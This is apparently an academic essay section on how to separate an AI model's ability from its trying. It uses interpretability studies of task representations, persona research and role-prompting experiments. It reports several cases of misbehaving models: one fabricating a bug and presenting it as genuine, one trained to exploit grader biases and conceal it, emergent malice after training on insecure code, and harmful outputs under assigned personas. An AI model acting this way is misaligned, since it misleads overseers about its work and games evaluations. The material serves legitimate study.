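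Romero-Alvarado, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues (2026), in *Capabilities Ain't All You Need*, extend this approach to tendencies, such as how readily a model answers questions when it doesn't know the answer. Too little of this tendency makes it withhold right answers, and too much makes it give wrong ones. Their formula therefore gives each question a lower and an upper limit, and success is likely only when the tendency lies between them. They measured tendencies on easy questions, assuming that ability would not limit performance, whereas Everitt and colleagues measured ability on small tasks, assuming that lack of trying would not.

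The study tested 12 models, including several reasoning models, on 360 questions, half of them unanswerable. It used ratings of the abilities each question required to predict which ones a model would get right. Adding ratings for the tendency to answer beyond one's knowledge improved the predictions by about 0.02 on average, on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. The gain is small, but it suggests that ability and tendency can each help predict success.

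None of their four tendencies was effort. Romero, Li and colleagues (2026), in *A Battery for AI Propensity Measurement*, have since published questions for 28 tendencies, including conscientiousness and the need for achievement. So far they have checked whether a language model can recover the questions' intended scoring, which does not show how conscientious any AI system is.

Trying may be harder to add than these other tendencies. Romero-Alvarado and colleagues prove that their formula becomes the ordinary formula for ability when a tendency has no upper limit, meaning that more of it never does harm. Trying harder seldom does harm, so on most tasks it would affect success exactly as more ability would, and data on success alone could not separate the two. Tasks on which longer reasoning makes models worse, like those of Gema and colleagues, are an exception, but they measure length of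 reasoning, which may not be the same as trying.

To separate ability from trying, an evaluator therefore needs evidence of trying other than success. The number of times a model measures a block is one example, and directedness or an internal state might provide others. Goal-directedness then expresses how much a model tries, but the evaluator has to identify the trying by other means.

### Goal-directedness and the five tests

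Goal-directedness does poorly on independence because an evaluator calculates it from how well the model did. It still differs from success, since a model that often fails can get a high value if it fails equally often on the subtasks. But an evaluator can't calculate it for a single output without first knowing whether that output succeeded.

It also gives a degree, while the test of absence requires a yes-or-no answer. In the first example, the model might have scored about 16 on every run, or it might have scored 18 on three runs out of four and played at random on the fourth. The average is about 16 either way, but only the second case includes a run that an evaluator should probably discard. Everitt and colleagues also excluded runs in which a model didn't finish within a reasonable number of steps, usually around 100. Some of these may have been the clearest cases of not trying.

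The measure is more specific than a count of tokens, because the evaluator chooses a goal and scores the model against it. A high value is good evidence that the model's behaviour served that goal, but a low value doesn't show what else the model was doing. Arghal and colleagues found that the model was drawn to the useless key by counting how often it picked up the key and how many of its wrong steps led towards it.

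Goal-directedness does fairly well on the test of subject. The same network does the subtasks and the full task, so the abilities it fails to use are its own. The user supplies the encouragement, which complicates this slightly, but "really go for it" contains no information about which block is taller.

Detecting a shortfall requires many runs and a task that can be divided into parts. These requirements are much easier to meet for building towers than for writing a legal brief. The method also fails when a model holds back on the subtasks as well as the full task, because the subtask results then understate its ability.

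## Task goals inside the model: evidence from interpretability

On the fourth proposal, a model tries to do a task when one of its internal states represents that task and steers the output. A model that got 347 × 86 wrong would still have tried to multiply if a state representing multiplication had shaped its answer. Internal states might also show that a model is holding back on every part of a task, which its scores won't show. Harding and Sharadin suggest looking inside the model when its behaviour doesn't settle what its aim is.

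For every token, a language model computes a list of numbers called a hidden state. Each layer takes this list as input and adds to it, and the final version determines the scores for the next token. Attention heads are the parts of a layer that bring in information from earlier tokens. Researchers can record these numbers, train a probe to predict something from them, or change them while the model is running and check whether the output changes.

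### Finding a state for antonyms

In *Function Vectors in Large Language Models*, Todd, Li and colleagues (2023) looked for the internal states that carry a task when a prompt sets it through examples. Their tasks included giving the opposite of a word, and their models included GPT-J, a base model with 28 layers of 16 attention heads each.

The researchers began with prompts that listed pairs of opposites, such as "hot: cold" and "tall: short", and ended with a new word. They kept the prompts that GPT-J answered correctly, recorded the output of every attention head at the last token, and averaged each head's output over the prompts. The prompts contained different words but shared a task, so the averages should mostly reflect the task.

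The researchers then looked for the heads that mattered. They shuffled the answers so that the pairs no longer followed a rule ("hot: short", "tall: cold"), which made GPT-J less likely to give the right opposite of the new word. Next, they replaced one head's output with its average from the unshuffled prompts and measured the head's effect as the number of percentage points by which the probability of the right answer rose. They did this for all 448 heads, averaged each head's effect over many tasks, and selected the ten heads with the largest averages. They added up these ten heads' average outputs on the antonym prompts and called the sum the function vector for antonyms.

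Finally, they added this vector to GPT-J's hidden state, about a third of the way through the network, while the model continued ordinary sentences that contained no examples. One sentence began 'The word "x", means', with a test word in place of x. Adding the vector raised the rate at which GPT-J produced the word's opposite from 1.5% to 55.2%. When the sentence began "The word x can be understood as a synonym for", the rate rose from 2.4% to 52.7%, even though an opposite is the wrong way to finish that sentence.

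The vector seems to specify which task to do, while the rest of the network performs it. Adding the vector in late layers had much less effect, which suggests that the layers after it are needed to compute the opposite. The conditional analysis relies on a similar division between aim and competence.

Hendel, Geva and Globerson (2023), in *In-Context Learning Creates Task Vectors*, used a simpler method. They copied the whole hidden state at one middle layer, without selecting heads, from a prompt with examples into a prompt that contained only a new word. Models kept about 80–90% of the accuracy they had with examples when given this "task vector", but only 10–20% when given neither examples nor the vector.

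Hendel and colleagues also inserted the vector for one task while the prompt gave examples of another. When the examples put verbs into the past tense and the vector was for the "-ing" form, the model produced the "-ing" form 95% of the time. For two other pairs of tasks, it did the vector's task 77% and 78% of the time.

Both studies used very simple tasks, and their models are now old. Later attempts with newer models have had mixed results. *Just-in-time and distributed task representations in language models* (2025) found that the two methods extract similar representations, but that function vectors failed to make Gemma 3 models do a task without examples. *Attention Mean Fields Predict Average Representation Dynamics and Reveal Context-Specific Computation* (2026) selected heads with a measure that needs no shuffled prompts and still transferred tasks such as antonyms. How task vectors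 form and work remains poorly understood, according to *Understanding Task Vectors in In-Context Learning* (2025). Repairing a large program is also much more complex than producing antonyms, so these findings may not extend to it.

### Instructions and examples

Evaluators usually tell a model what to do, with or without examples. If one state were the model's aim, we might expect to find it both when a prompt says "Map a country to its capital city" and when it lists Japan with Tokyo and Chile with Santiago. In *Do different prompting methods yield a common task representation in language models?*, Davidson, Gureckis and colleagues (2025) tested this by extending Todd's method to instructions, using about 50 simple tasks.

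Vectors extracted from instructions made models do the tasks. In the best models, they raised accuracy on prompts with no instructions or examples from below 20% to above 50%. But these vectors came mostly from different attention heads than the vectors extracted from examples. The two sets of 20 most important heads shared only four heads in Llama-3.1-8B and seven in Llama-3.2-3B. This overlap is still much greater than chance, since two random sets of 20 from Llama-3.1-8B's 1,024 heads would share fewer than one on average.

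Adding both vectors usually worked better than adding one, as we would expect if they carried different information. But adding the same vector twice did about as well in some models, so part of the benefit may come from a stronger push in the same direction. Davidson and colleagues also note that they can't rule out a common representation that their method missed.

If there really are several states, none of them is *the* goal of giving opposites, but the proposal could still be right. We would say that two people are both trying to give opposites even if one worked out the task from examples, the other was told what to do, and they remember different things. The model's states would need to have the same effect on the output. In practice, an evaluator who searches for one of these states could miss another that has the same effect.

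### Signals that a model will follow an instruction

Function vectors encode which task to do, but a different signal might encode whether the model is going to do it. Heo, Heinze-Deml and colleagues (2024), in *Do LLMs “Know” Internally When They Follow Instructions?*, looked for such a signal in four small chat models. They paired 100 writing tasks, such as writing a résumé, with five kinds of instruction that a program could check, such as including certain keywords. They then trained probes on the model's internal state after it had processed the prompt but before it began its response.

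Given a random response that followed its instruction and a random one that did not, the probes ranked the first above the second 74–88% of the time on new tasks, depending on the model. On new kinds of instruction, they did so only 50–56% of the time, and guessing would give 50%. Increasing the number of kinds of instruction from five to 25 did not help. The probes therefore did not find a general state of accepting instructions, though the models may still have one.

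The signal that Heo and colleagues did find is hard to interpret because they trained the probes to predict success. A model that tries to avoid a word but uses it anyway counts as a failure, just like a model that ignores the instruction. The signal depended more on the wording of the prompt than on the difficulty of the task or instruction. This might mean that it reflects taking up an instruction more than ability, but unclear wording can also make an instruction harder to interpret. The signal has some influence on the output, but not much. When the researchers changed the hidden state in the direction that the probe associated with success, models followed 2 to 6 percentage points more of the instructions, while random changes made them follow 2 to 8 points fewer.

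### Information, use and error

A probe can make good predictions from information that the model does not use. Tree rings carry information about a tree's age, as *The Presupposition Problem in Representation Genesis* (2026) observes, but nothing in the tree uses the rings to keep track of its age. *Representation in large language models* (2025) discusses three criteria that Harding, the co-author of Harding and Sharadin, proposed in 2023 for counting a pattern of activity as a representation:

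- The pattern carries information about the thing it represents.
- The system uses that information to do its task.
- The pattern can misrepresent, and a misrepresentation can explain a failure.

The antonym vector meets the first criterion, since it differs from the vectors for other tasks. It is less clear that Todd's experiment shows that the model uses this vector, because a vector that researchers add might steer a model that doesn't ordinarily rely on it. Hendel's experiment with conflicting tasks is better evidence. The past-tense examples were still in the prompt, but they had little effect once the researchers overwrote the hidden state, so the model was probably relying on that state to determine the task.

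Information alone can't show that a state is wrong. *Use and usability* (2026) gives the example of someone wearing prisms that shift everything she sees. At first she reaches to the wrong side of an object, even though her visual states carry as much information about where it is as anyone else's. To say that they misrepresent its position, we have to consider how she uses them to guide her hand.

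The third criterion is harder to apply to goals, because an unmet goal isn't false, just as a shopping list isn't false when the shop has run out of eggs. But a task representation can be wrong about what the prompt asked for. Suppose a prompt asks for a synonym of "hot", but a state representing the antonym task steers the output, and the model produces "cold". The evaluator could then say that the model did the wrong task competently, which is a better reason to discard the output than just that it was wrong.

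*Representation in large language models* leaves out Harding's third criterion, arguing that neither representation nor misrepresentation explains anything on its own. That seems right for tasks, since a model whose internal state correctly represents the task of finding a synonym will still fail if it doesn't know one.

### Mentioned and adopted tasks

A prompt can mention a task without setting it. If a user asks for a French translation of "Give the opposite of hot", a model that outputs "cold" has done the quoted task instead of the one it was given. *Find the Intention of Instruction* (2024) tested models on prompts that listed several instructions only as options to choose between. Most of the models frequently followed one of these instructions instead of choosing. Later models probably do this less often, but the mistake is useful for testing what an internal state represents.

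Several kinds of internal evidence do not show whether a model has adopted a task or the prompt has only mentioned it. *Large Language Models Encode Semantics and Alignment in Linearly Separable Representations* (2025) detected from a model's states whether a question came with an instruction to think step by step. Other added text might also leave a detectable trace, so this result does not show that the model had adopted the instruction. In *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026), models represented a word more strongly than usual when a prompt told them to think about it, and most also did so when told *not* to think about it.

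A better test would compare two prompts that contain the same words:

- Given: "Give the opposite of this word: hot."
- Quoted: "Translate this sentence into French: 'Give the opposite of this word: hot.'"

A state that only registers talk of opposites should be about equally strong whether the prompt gives the instruction or quotes it. A state of adopting the task should be strong when the prompt gives the instruction and weak when the prompt quotes it, except that it should also be strong on any runs where the model mistakenly outputs "cold" for the quoted version. These mistaken runs are especially informative because the wording is the same as on the correct runs, and only what the model does with it differs.

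The evaluator should then move the state from one condition to the other. If the state from the given version makes the model output "cold" for the quoted version, that state helps determine which task the model does. She should also vary the wording and the task, since a state that works for only one sentence might encode something else about that sentence.

*Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Gurnee and colleagues, July 2026) includes an experiment that comes close to this. The researchers developed the Jacobian lens, a method for reading hidden states as words. For each word in a model's vocabulary, they calculated how a small change in the hidden state would alter the model's tendency to produce that word, immediately or later, averaged over a thousand texts. Applied to a single state, the lens ranks the words that the state disposes the model to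 produce, even if the model never produces them. The researchers call the part of a model's states that the lens reads the J-space.

In the experiment, a prompt described a series of past choices between A and B that ended with A. It stated that the last result had made the model either happy or sad, and it included an instruction to consider whether to repeat the choice or switch, so both strategies were in the prompt. At the end of the prompt, the lens showed words such as "repeat" in the happy version and "switch" in the sad one. When the researchers swapped these internal states between the versions, the model's choice changed from A to B in the happy version and from B to A in the sad one.

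This is good evidence that the state carried the selected strategy and affected the choice. The exchange is stronger evidence than the reading alone, because Gurnee and colleagues found that just mentioning a concept could make it appear in the lens almost as strongly as instructing the model to focus on it.

Adopting a task is also different from being able to do it. Refusal seems to have its own internal correlates, separable from those of knowledge, so a model could represent both a request and its answer and still decline.

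### Plans, silent tasks and standing goals

A goal usually has to guide more than the next word. Gurnee and colleagues, who mostly studied Claude Sonnet 4.5, gave a model the line "The soldier marched into the night" and had it complete the couplet. At the start of the second line, the lens already showed "fight", and the model went on to write "Prepared to face the coming fight." When the researchers replaced the state for "fight" with the one for "light", the line ended "morning light" instead. The word before the rhyme also changed, from "coming" to "morning", so the state for the planned ending affected the words leading up to it. A person trying to do something fits means to ends in a similar way.

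A model can also hold a task that doesn't affect what it is writing. The researchers told Sonnet 4.5 to work out 3² − 2 in its head while copying a sentence about a painting. The model copied the sentence normally, but partway through, the lens showed "nine" in some layers and "seven" in later ones.

The silent calculation resembles the naked trying of a paralysed person. The current proposal would not count it as an attempt, because the state did not steer the output. A more natural requirement would be only that a state steer the model's processing, including processing that does not appear in the output. The difference hardly matters for most evaluations, which score only the output.

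A model may have used a state even if that state fades before the output. *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* reports that the word Claude Opus 4.1 had to think about was no longer detectable by the last layer, and concludes that it had effectively no effect on the output. That may be true there. But Gurnee and colleagues found that the last few layers generally carry the next word anyway, and a planned rhyme can influence the next word even when the rhyme itself comes later. Changing the state and checking whether the output changes is a safer test of whether the model used it than finding the layer where the signal disappears.

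A model working as an agent has to keep to a goal for much longer than it takes to write a line of verse. In one of Gurnee and colleagues' cases, Claude Opus 4.6 had to find a bug in a large program. It failed, and decided to insert a made-up bug and present it as one it had found. The lens showed "fake" at the word "add" in the model's text, before the model had written anything about deception.

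This state may mark when the model stopped trying to find a real bug. It may also be more like a comment on what the model was doing than an aim. When Sonnet 4.5 counted to five, for example, the lens showed "halfway" and "done", which describe progress through a task. For the invented bug, the researchers report only what the lens showed, so the state for "fake" may or may not have influenced what the model did next.

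A goal can also be present in a model without affecting its current task. The researchers examined a model that others had trained to exploit biases in the automatic graders used in post-training, and to hide that it was doing so. The lens showed "reward" and "bias" at the start of the model's responses even for unrelated prompts, such as "What is 17 times 23?". It showed neither word for a comparison model without the hidden objective. Nothing suggests that the objective affected the multiplication, so a wrong product should still count as a failed attempt to multiply. An evaluator needs to know which of a model's goals influenced a given output.

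### Success without the state

Models can also succeed at a task when the relevant state is absent from the J-space, or present there but unused. Gurnee and colleagues gave Sonnet 4.5 eight short passages whose language was clear but never stated. For one in Spanish, they replaced the state for "Spanish" with the one for "French". The model then said the passage was in French, and named Victor Hugo when asked for a famous author in that language. But when it had to continue the passage, it still wrote fluent Spanish. The lens had shown "Spanish" about as often when the model was continuing the passage as in the other tasks.

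In another experiment, the model had to continue a passage with line breaks at a regular width. It broke the lines in roughly the right place, although the lens showed no numbers. When the researchers asked the model how long a line was, the lens did show numbers, and changing them changed the answer from 46 to 65.

They also suppressed the ten strongest words in the J-space at every token, across many layers. Accuracy on questions that require an unstated intermediate step fell almost to zero, but the model was hardly worse at multiple-choice factual recall or at judging whether a text is positive or negative. Anthropic says Claude still interacted normally but lost its "higher-order cognitive functions". Performance on school mathematics problems fell less when the model wrote out its steps than when it answered directly. The researchers attribute this to the model writing down what it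 would otherwise carry internally. If so, a reasoning model's goal may partly be in its text, where a search of hidden states alone would not find it.

Ability claims need the looser sense of trying, in which the model tries to keep writing Spanish and to break its lines at the right width. One could say that it does not *try* to do these things, which would fit Wittgenstein's view. But an evaluator who counted only successes that depended on a state in the J-space would have to exclude much of what the model does best.

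Another response is that the model does have internal states for these tasks, but they lie outside the J-space. This must be partly right for the line breaks, since the model could not have placed them well without some information about width. The lens is also known to miss concepts that don't have a single token in the model's vocabulary. Failing to find a state is therefore weak evidence that the model wasn't trying. If the lens does find a state that steered a wrong answer, that is much stronger evidence that the model was trying, and the answer should count against its ability.

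### Task representations and the five tests

This proposal is attractive mainly because the vectors are specific to the task. Hendel and colleagues extracted 50 vectors for each task, using different examples, and the vectors clustered by task. For French-to-English translation, some of the words most closely associated with the vector, such as "English", described the task even though they had not appeared in the prompt. It is uncertain how fine these distinctions are. Calculating a product and estimating it might involve different states, or the same state followed by different processing.

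Whether the proposal satisfies independence depends on how researchers identify the state. Todd and colleagues and Davidson and colleagues built their vectors from prompts that the model answered correctly. *Task Vectors in In-Context Learning* (2025) is stricter, counting a task vector as formed only if it works almost as well as the examples do. By that standard, a state that represented the task but led to bad answers would not count. *Patches of Nonlinearity* (2026) calls it reasonable to suppose that a model that cannot do a task also lacks a representation of the instruction. If that is true, an evaluator who required the representation would discard the failures that best show inability.

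*Patches of Nonlinearity* also measures whether an answer is of a kind that the instruction allows, even if the answer is wrong. For a question about the capital of Australia, "Sydney" would presumably pass and "purple" would not. An evaluator could search for the task state in runs that gave a wrong answer of the allowed kind. If the state appeared in those runs and steered the output, she would have found failed attempts without defining an attempt by its success.

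To show that an output was not an attempt under this proposal, an evaluator has to distinguish a state that is present from one that affects the output. A model that outputs "The working is left to the reader" may well have a state for multiplication, because the prompt contains a multiplication problem. The evaluator would have to suppress that state and find that the sentence stayed the same. She would need such an experiment for each doubtful output, and a rule for how much influence the state must have for the output to count as an attempt.

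The test of subject is easier to pass here than for a user's effort or an example in the prompt, because the network that carries the state also has the ability. Interventions make this slightly less clear, since it is natural to say that Todd and colleagues got GPT-J to produce opposites when they added the antonym vector without a request for them in the prompt. The successes still show what GPT-J could do, because the vector was the same for every test word, like the opening "Alright" in the base-model experiments.

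Detectability is the weakest point. An evaluator needs access to a model's internal states, which developers of commercial models seldom give to outsiders. Even with access, interventions do not always work. Gurnee and colleagues tested 50 questions with an unstated intermediate step, such as "How many legs does the animal that spins webs have?" When they replaced the internal state for that step (here, "spider") with another, the answer changed as predicted on 70% of trials with Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5, and on 54% with the smaller Haiku 4.5.

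## Personas: experiments and arguments about who is trying

Suppose a user tells a chat model to play a seven-year-old and then asks for 7 × 8. The model outputs 54 instead of the correct answer, 56. A researcher who looked inside the network might find a state for multiplication that steered this output. The researcher would then know that something had tried to multiply the numbers, but would still not know who or what had tried.

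The child seems to have tried to multiply 7 by 8 and failed, so under the conditional analysis, her answer of 54 is evidence that she can't do it. The Assistant, the model's usual persona, seems to have tried to portray a child and succeeded, since many seven-year-olds get 7 × 8 wrong. For the Assistant, then, 54 is evidence about acting, not arithmetic. The network only computed scores for tokens, so perhaps it tried nothing. The analysis gives no result for the network until something stands in for trying.

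### Simulators, agent models and role play

In 2022, the pseudonymous blogger janus proposed that a base model is a simulator. *Large language models are able to downplay their cognitive abilities* (Milička, Marklová and colleagues, 2024) explains that, on this view, the network has no agency of its own, and only the characters that a prompt brings about have agency. Similarly, a weather simulator follows the same equations in a storm and in a calm, and we wouldn't say it tries to produce either. On this view, it was the child character, not the network, that tried to multiply.

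Jacob Andreas argued for a related view in the same year. What people write depends on what they believe and want, so a network that predicts text well has to model the beliefs and aims of whoever is writing. Its training text comes from many authors who disagree, so the network as a whole need not have one consistent set of beliefs or aims, although it can represent those of a particular author or character.

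Murray Shanahan and two colleagues recommended in 2023 that we describe chat models as playing roles. One of their examples is the game of twenty questions. A person who plays fairly picks an object first and then answers yes or no about it, but a chat model may never pick one. If the user gives up and asks what the object was, the model names something that fits its earlier answers. If the user regenerates that reply, the model may name a different object that also fits.

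The child in the first example may be just as indefinite. The prompt doesn't specify whether she has learned her eight times table, so a second run could output 56. An evaluator who runs the prompt 100 times may be testing many slightly different children rather than one child who sometimes slips. This is less certain for newer models. A reasoning model can write down an object before the game starts, and Claude Sonnet 4.5's silent arithmetic suggests that a model might also hold one internally. A current model might therefore fix what the child knows without revealing it in the output.

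### The persona selection model

In *The Persona Selection Model*, Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026) apply these ideas to commercial chat models. They work at Anthropic, which makes Claude, and they credit the general idea to janus, Andreas, Shanahan and others. On their account, the first stage of training teaches a network to simulate a huge variety of characters, and post-training selects and refines one of them, the Assistant, so someone who chats with Claude is mostly dealing with that character.

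Marks and colleagues illustrate the first stage with a story about Linda, who wants her former colleague David to recommend her for a job that he secretly wants himself. They gave the opening to the base model behind Claude Sonnet 4.5, which continued the story with David writing a lukewarm reference. It is hard to see how a network could write this without modelling what David wants and what Linda doesn't know. Marks and colleagues think it may be a mistake to attribute goals to the network, but they find it sensible to attribute them to David and to the Assistant.

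Some of their evidence comes from surprising effects of narrow training. Models trained to write insecure code in response to ordinary requests have later expressed a desire to harm people, although the training examples never mentioned such a desire. Marks and colleagues argue that a malicious character might write insecure code without being asked, so the training makes the Assistant more like a malicious character. If the prompts explicitly ask for insecure code, writing it is no longer a sign of malice, and the wider change in behaviour does not appear. The code alone cannot easily explain this difference, since it is the same in both cases.

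Research on internal states points to the same conclusion. Other researchers found a pattern of activity inside versions of GPT-4o that had changed in this way. The pattern strongly controlled the bad behaviour, and it was also active when the model read quotations from morally questionable characters. Models also sometimes describe themselves as human, which is easier to understand if the Assistant draws on human characters. For example, a Claude model running a vending machine business told a customer it was wearing a navy blue blazer.

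Some behaviour is less human-like. For example, models have stated that 9.11 is greater than 9.9, an error few people with their mathematical knowledge would make. Marks and colleagues attribute such errors to the network's limited ability to portray the Assistant. This is plausible, but it makes their account hard to refute, because human-like behaviour supports it and odd behaviour can be attributed to poor portrayal. They also describe the network as "trying", in quotation marks, to simulate the Assistant, so the question of what counts as trying also applies to the network's portrayal of the Assistant.

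### The masked creature and the neutral engine

Marks and colleagues leave open whether the Assistant accounts for everything a chat model does, and contrast two pictures. In one, the network is an alien creature, often called a shoggoth after the monsters in H. P. Lovecraft's stories, and the Assistant is its mask. The creature has its own aims and plays the Assistant only because doing so serves them. In the other, the network is like an operating system running a simulation, and the Assistant is a person inside the simulation. The operating system has no aims, so there is no agent behind the Assistant.

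On the first picture, the answer 54 could serve a purpose that neither the child nor the Assistant has. On the second, the answer can still be wrong because of a fault in the simulation, but not because the network wanted it to be.

Marks and colleagues report evidence against the extreme version of each view. When they gave Claude Opus 4.6 the request "Please write me a poem about cats" without the usual chat formatting, it continued the text as though the request were part of a computer file instead of writing a poem. Post-trained networks usually behave much like base models outside chats, whereas a creature with standing aims might be expected to pursue them there too.

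In another experiment, the prompt contained only a user's message, which broke off just before giving the result of a coin flip. The user had promised to set a problem about dice if the coin landed heads, or ask for a program for poisoning a city's water if it landed tails. Sonnet 4.5 continued with "heads" 88% of the time and "tails" 1% of the time. Across many variants, its base model typically gave the two results about equal probability. The Assistant's preferences therefore seem to affect text that the Assistant isn't writing. The network may have such preferences itself, or the Assistant's traits may carry over into everything the network produces. Marks and colleagues don't think the experiment shows which explanation is right.

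They also give a general reason to expect personas to explain most goal-directed behaviour. A network that can already simulate people with goals can meet the demands of post-training by adapting this skill, which is probably easier than developing goals in some other way. But networks trained from scratch to play chess and Go pursue winning without any human characters to draw on, and more extensive post-training might likewise give language models aims that belong to no persona.

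Marks and colleagues describe a possibility between the two pictures, in which a network learns which character to use for which question. They imagine a network that can simulate Alice, who knows about events up to 2025, and Bob, whose knowledge ends in 2020. Its developers train it to deny knowing what happened at the 2024 Olympics. It might do this by simulating an Alice who lies, or by switching to Bob, who doesn't know. If it switches, no character lies or holds back, even though the network can produce the information.

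### Objections to persona talk

Critics object that talk of personas makes a way of writing sound like a person. *Deanthropomorphising NLP* (2024) discusses Google's LaMDA model, which could answer questions as Mount Everest after a suitable prompt. The paper argues that when such a model seems conscious, it is simulating a style of language, since it would have adopted another character just as readily. *Artificial stupidity or logimorphism?* (2026) adds that chatbots that speak in the first person persuade users that there is a real intellect and personality at work, and that developers encourage this impression.

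These are good reasons not to infer a conscious self from a persona, but weaker reasons not to use personas to explain a model's mistakes. We can say that Sherlock Holmes overlooked a clue without believing that he existed. If telling a model to play a child changes which answers it gets wrong, the role affects more than style, and an evaluator has to take it into account.

Some personas are also steadier than others. *Three frameworks for AI mentality* compares base models to the Surrealist game of exquisite corpse, in which each player adds to a picture or story after seeing only a fragment of it. Base models often shift between voices in this way, whereas post-trained assistants keep to a role fairly consistently. The Assistant is therefore a better candidate for the one who tries than the narrator of a base model's next paragraph.

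Chalmers's candidate for the subject is something tied to a particular conversation. In the first example, the Assistant's portrayal and the child's answer occur in the same conversation, so we might say that one subject tried to portray a child and, as part of that, did not try to get 7 × 8 right, much as an actor playing a bad pianist doesn't try to play well. This description is natural, but it applies to a subject tied to one conversation, and the evaluator's claim is usually about what the model can do in others.

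### Expert roles and test scores

If personas differ in ability, assigning a better one should raise a model's scores. Salewski, Alaniz and colleagues tested this in *In-Context Impersonation Reveals Large Language Models' Strengths and Biases* (2023) with Vicuna-13B, an early open chat model. They gave it multiple-choice questions from MMLU and asked which answer it would choose if it were an expert in the subject, an expert in another subject, or a neutral character such as an average person. It did best on average as an expert in the subject, and worse as an expert in an unrelated field.

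*When "A Helpful Assistant" Is Not Really Helpful* (Zheng, Pei and colleagues, 2023) tested open models from four families on 2,410 MMLU questions. It compared each of 162 roles, ranging from mother to software engineer, with no role. No role gave a statistically significant improvement, and some lowered accuracy. Roles that matched the subject of a question did only slightly better than roles that didn't.

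The two results are compatible. An "average person" doesn't know much law, so answering as one gives a model reason to do badly. The role of a legal expert removes that reason, but it may not improve the model's answers compared with giving it no role. Salewski and colleagues' wording also changes the task. If someone asks which answer about Roman law you would choose if you were a car mechanic, it could be appropriate to choose a wrong one.

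Zheng and colleagues found that accuracy rose considerably when they picked the best role for each question after seeing the results. This is weak evidence of hidden ability. Each question had four options, so even ten random guesses would include the right answer about 94% of the time, and they had 162 roles to choose from. When they tried to predict the best role in advance, they often did no better than picking one at random.

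Giving a model a role has some effect beyond that of rewording the prompt. Luz de Araujo and Roth (2024), in *Helpful assistant or fruitful facilitator?*, gave seven models 162 personas and compared them with 30 paraphrases of "a helpful assistant". For every model and dataset, results varied more between the personas than between the paraphrases. But this variation need not reflect what a character would know. *Principled Personas* (2025) found that expert roles often helped or made no difference and occasionally did harm, and that irrelevant details such as a name or a colour frequently lowered scores, even in the largest models. A person's name has no bearing on how well they multiply, so such a drop is probably a fault in the portrayal.

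### Child roles and unwanted knowledge

Early experiments found that models did worse at tasks when playing young children. Salewski and colleagues had Vicuna-13B choose repeatedly between two options with different average rewards. It earned less when playing a two- or four-year-old than when playing a 13- or 20-year-old. In another task, ChatGPT played various roles while describing types of car, and an image classifier used the descriptions to identify the cars in photographs. The classifier was right about 4% of the time with descriptions ChatGPT wrote as a two-year-old and 54.9% with those it wrote as a 20-year-old.

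Milička and colleagues ran 1,296 trials in which GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 played children aged one to six. In one task, a boy called Maxi puts chocolate in a cupboard and leaves, and his mother moves it to a drawer. The child being tested must say where Maxi will look for it. Three-year-olds often fail this task, while most children over four correctly say the cupboard. The models' answers generally improved with the age of the child they played, but on this task GPT-4 was usually right even when playing a one-year-old.

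In some trials, the model first had to explain child development as an expert and then write the conversation. In one, a two-year-old answered "Cupboard!", and a note in brackets treated this correct answer as a mistake, explaining that a child of this age doesn't yet understand that other people have different beliefs. The child got the answer right because the expert failed at his task, the reverse of what happened with 7 × 8.

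Newer models often fail to imitate children because they answer too many questions correctly. In *"Act Like a 5th Grader" is Not Enough*, Balog and Bakken (2026) gave six models a reading test and told them to answer as a typical Norwegian pupil of 10 or 11, who might not always be correct. The models scored between 95.6% and 98.5%, while real pupils averaged 68.7%. In each model family the study compared, the stronger model's results were further from the pupils' results.

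The instruction may explain part of the gap. When most pupils get a question right, the typical answer is the right one, so a model that always gives the typical answer will score far above the average pupil. Each answer would be in character, but an average pupil would not get so many right. Balog and Bakken got closer to the pupils' results by limiting how many statements from the text the model could use when answering. The model then got questions wrong because it lacked the information, so there was no need to ask whether it was holding back.

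A more detailed role avoids the problem with typical answers. A pupil who always takes the smaller digit from the larger should get 26 for 52 − 38, so the right answer, 14, is clearly out of character. *Too Smart for Its Own Good?* (Xu, Beigman Klebanov and Mikeska, 2026) studied simulated pupils with detailed profiles of this sort, in conversations where people had already found lapses. In 37 to 67% of the lapses, depending on the lesson, the simulated pupil showed knowledge it shouldn't have had. When Xu and colleagues recreated such moments with GPT-5.5, lapses in conversations were slightly more common with high reasoning effort than with no reasoning. We would expect this difference if some of the effort went into solving the problem instead of portraying the pupil, but it doesn't show that effort caused the lapses.

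Other studies found similar difficulties. In *Simulating Students or Sycophantic Problem Solving?* (2026), seven models played students who had given a wrong answer, and they tended to abandon it whether or not the feedback they received addressed the mistake. *Learning to Make MISTAKEs* (2025) found that predicting a student's wrong answers was harder for models than solving the mathematics. According to *Towards Valid Student Simulation with Large Language Models* (2026), a model cannot "unknow" a method it has learned, even when a prompt tells it to act like a novice.

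Portraying inability is therefore itself an ability, which models can have to different degrees. A current model told to play a seven-year-old may well output 56. It would then have multiplied correctly but possibly failed to portray the child, so we would again judge the child and the Assistant differently.

### The Assistant Axis

A role in the prompt is only an instruction, and a model may follow it loosely. In *The Assistant Axis*, Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026) looked for the persona in the internal states of three open models (Gemma 2 27B, Qwen 3 32B and Llama 3.3 70B).

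The researchers chose 275 roles, such as editor, jester and ghost. For each role, they gave the model five instructions to play it and asked 240 questions under each, which produced 1,200 responses. They kept the responses in which the model took on the role, recorded its internal states while it wrote them, and averaged these into one list of numbers per role. They did the same for the model's normal responses as the Assistant. The Assistant Axis is the difference between the Assistant's average and the average of the roles the model played fully.

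Lu and colleagues also looked for the directions along which the roles differed most, without using the Assistant's responses. The main direction ran from characters such as ghosts and bards to reviewers and consultants, and it was similar in all three models. The Assistant lay close to one end of this direction and somewhere in the middle of the other main ones. Personas inside these models therefore seem to differ most in how much they resemble the Assistant.

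They then moved the models' internal states along the axis while the models responded. Qwen, told that it was a debugger and asked its name, normally answered that it was Qwen, a language model. When they moved its internal state away from the Assistant, it introduced itself as Alex Carter, a software developer with over a decade of experience. Moving the models' states much further often produced mystical or theatrical prose.

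Prompts that assigned the models a harmful persona got harmful responses 65 to 89% of the time, compared with 0.5 to 4.5% for the same kind of questions without a persona. Pushing the models towards the Assistant made harmful responses considerably less common. Since constant pushing might damage a model's abilities, Lu and colleagues also tried intervening only when the model's state fell below a set level on the axis. In Qwen and Llama, this reduced harmful responses by nearly 60% without lowering overall performance on tests of mathematics, general knowledge, following instructions and emotional intelligence.

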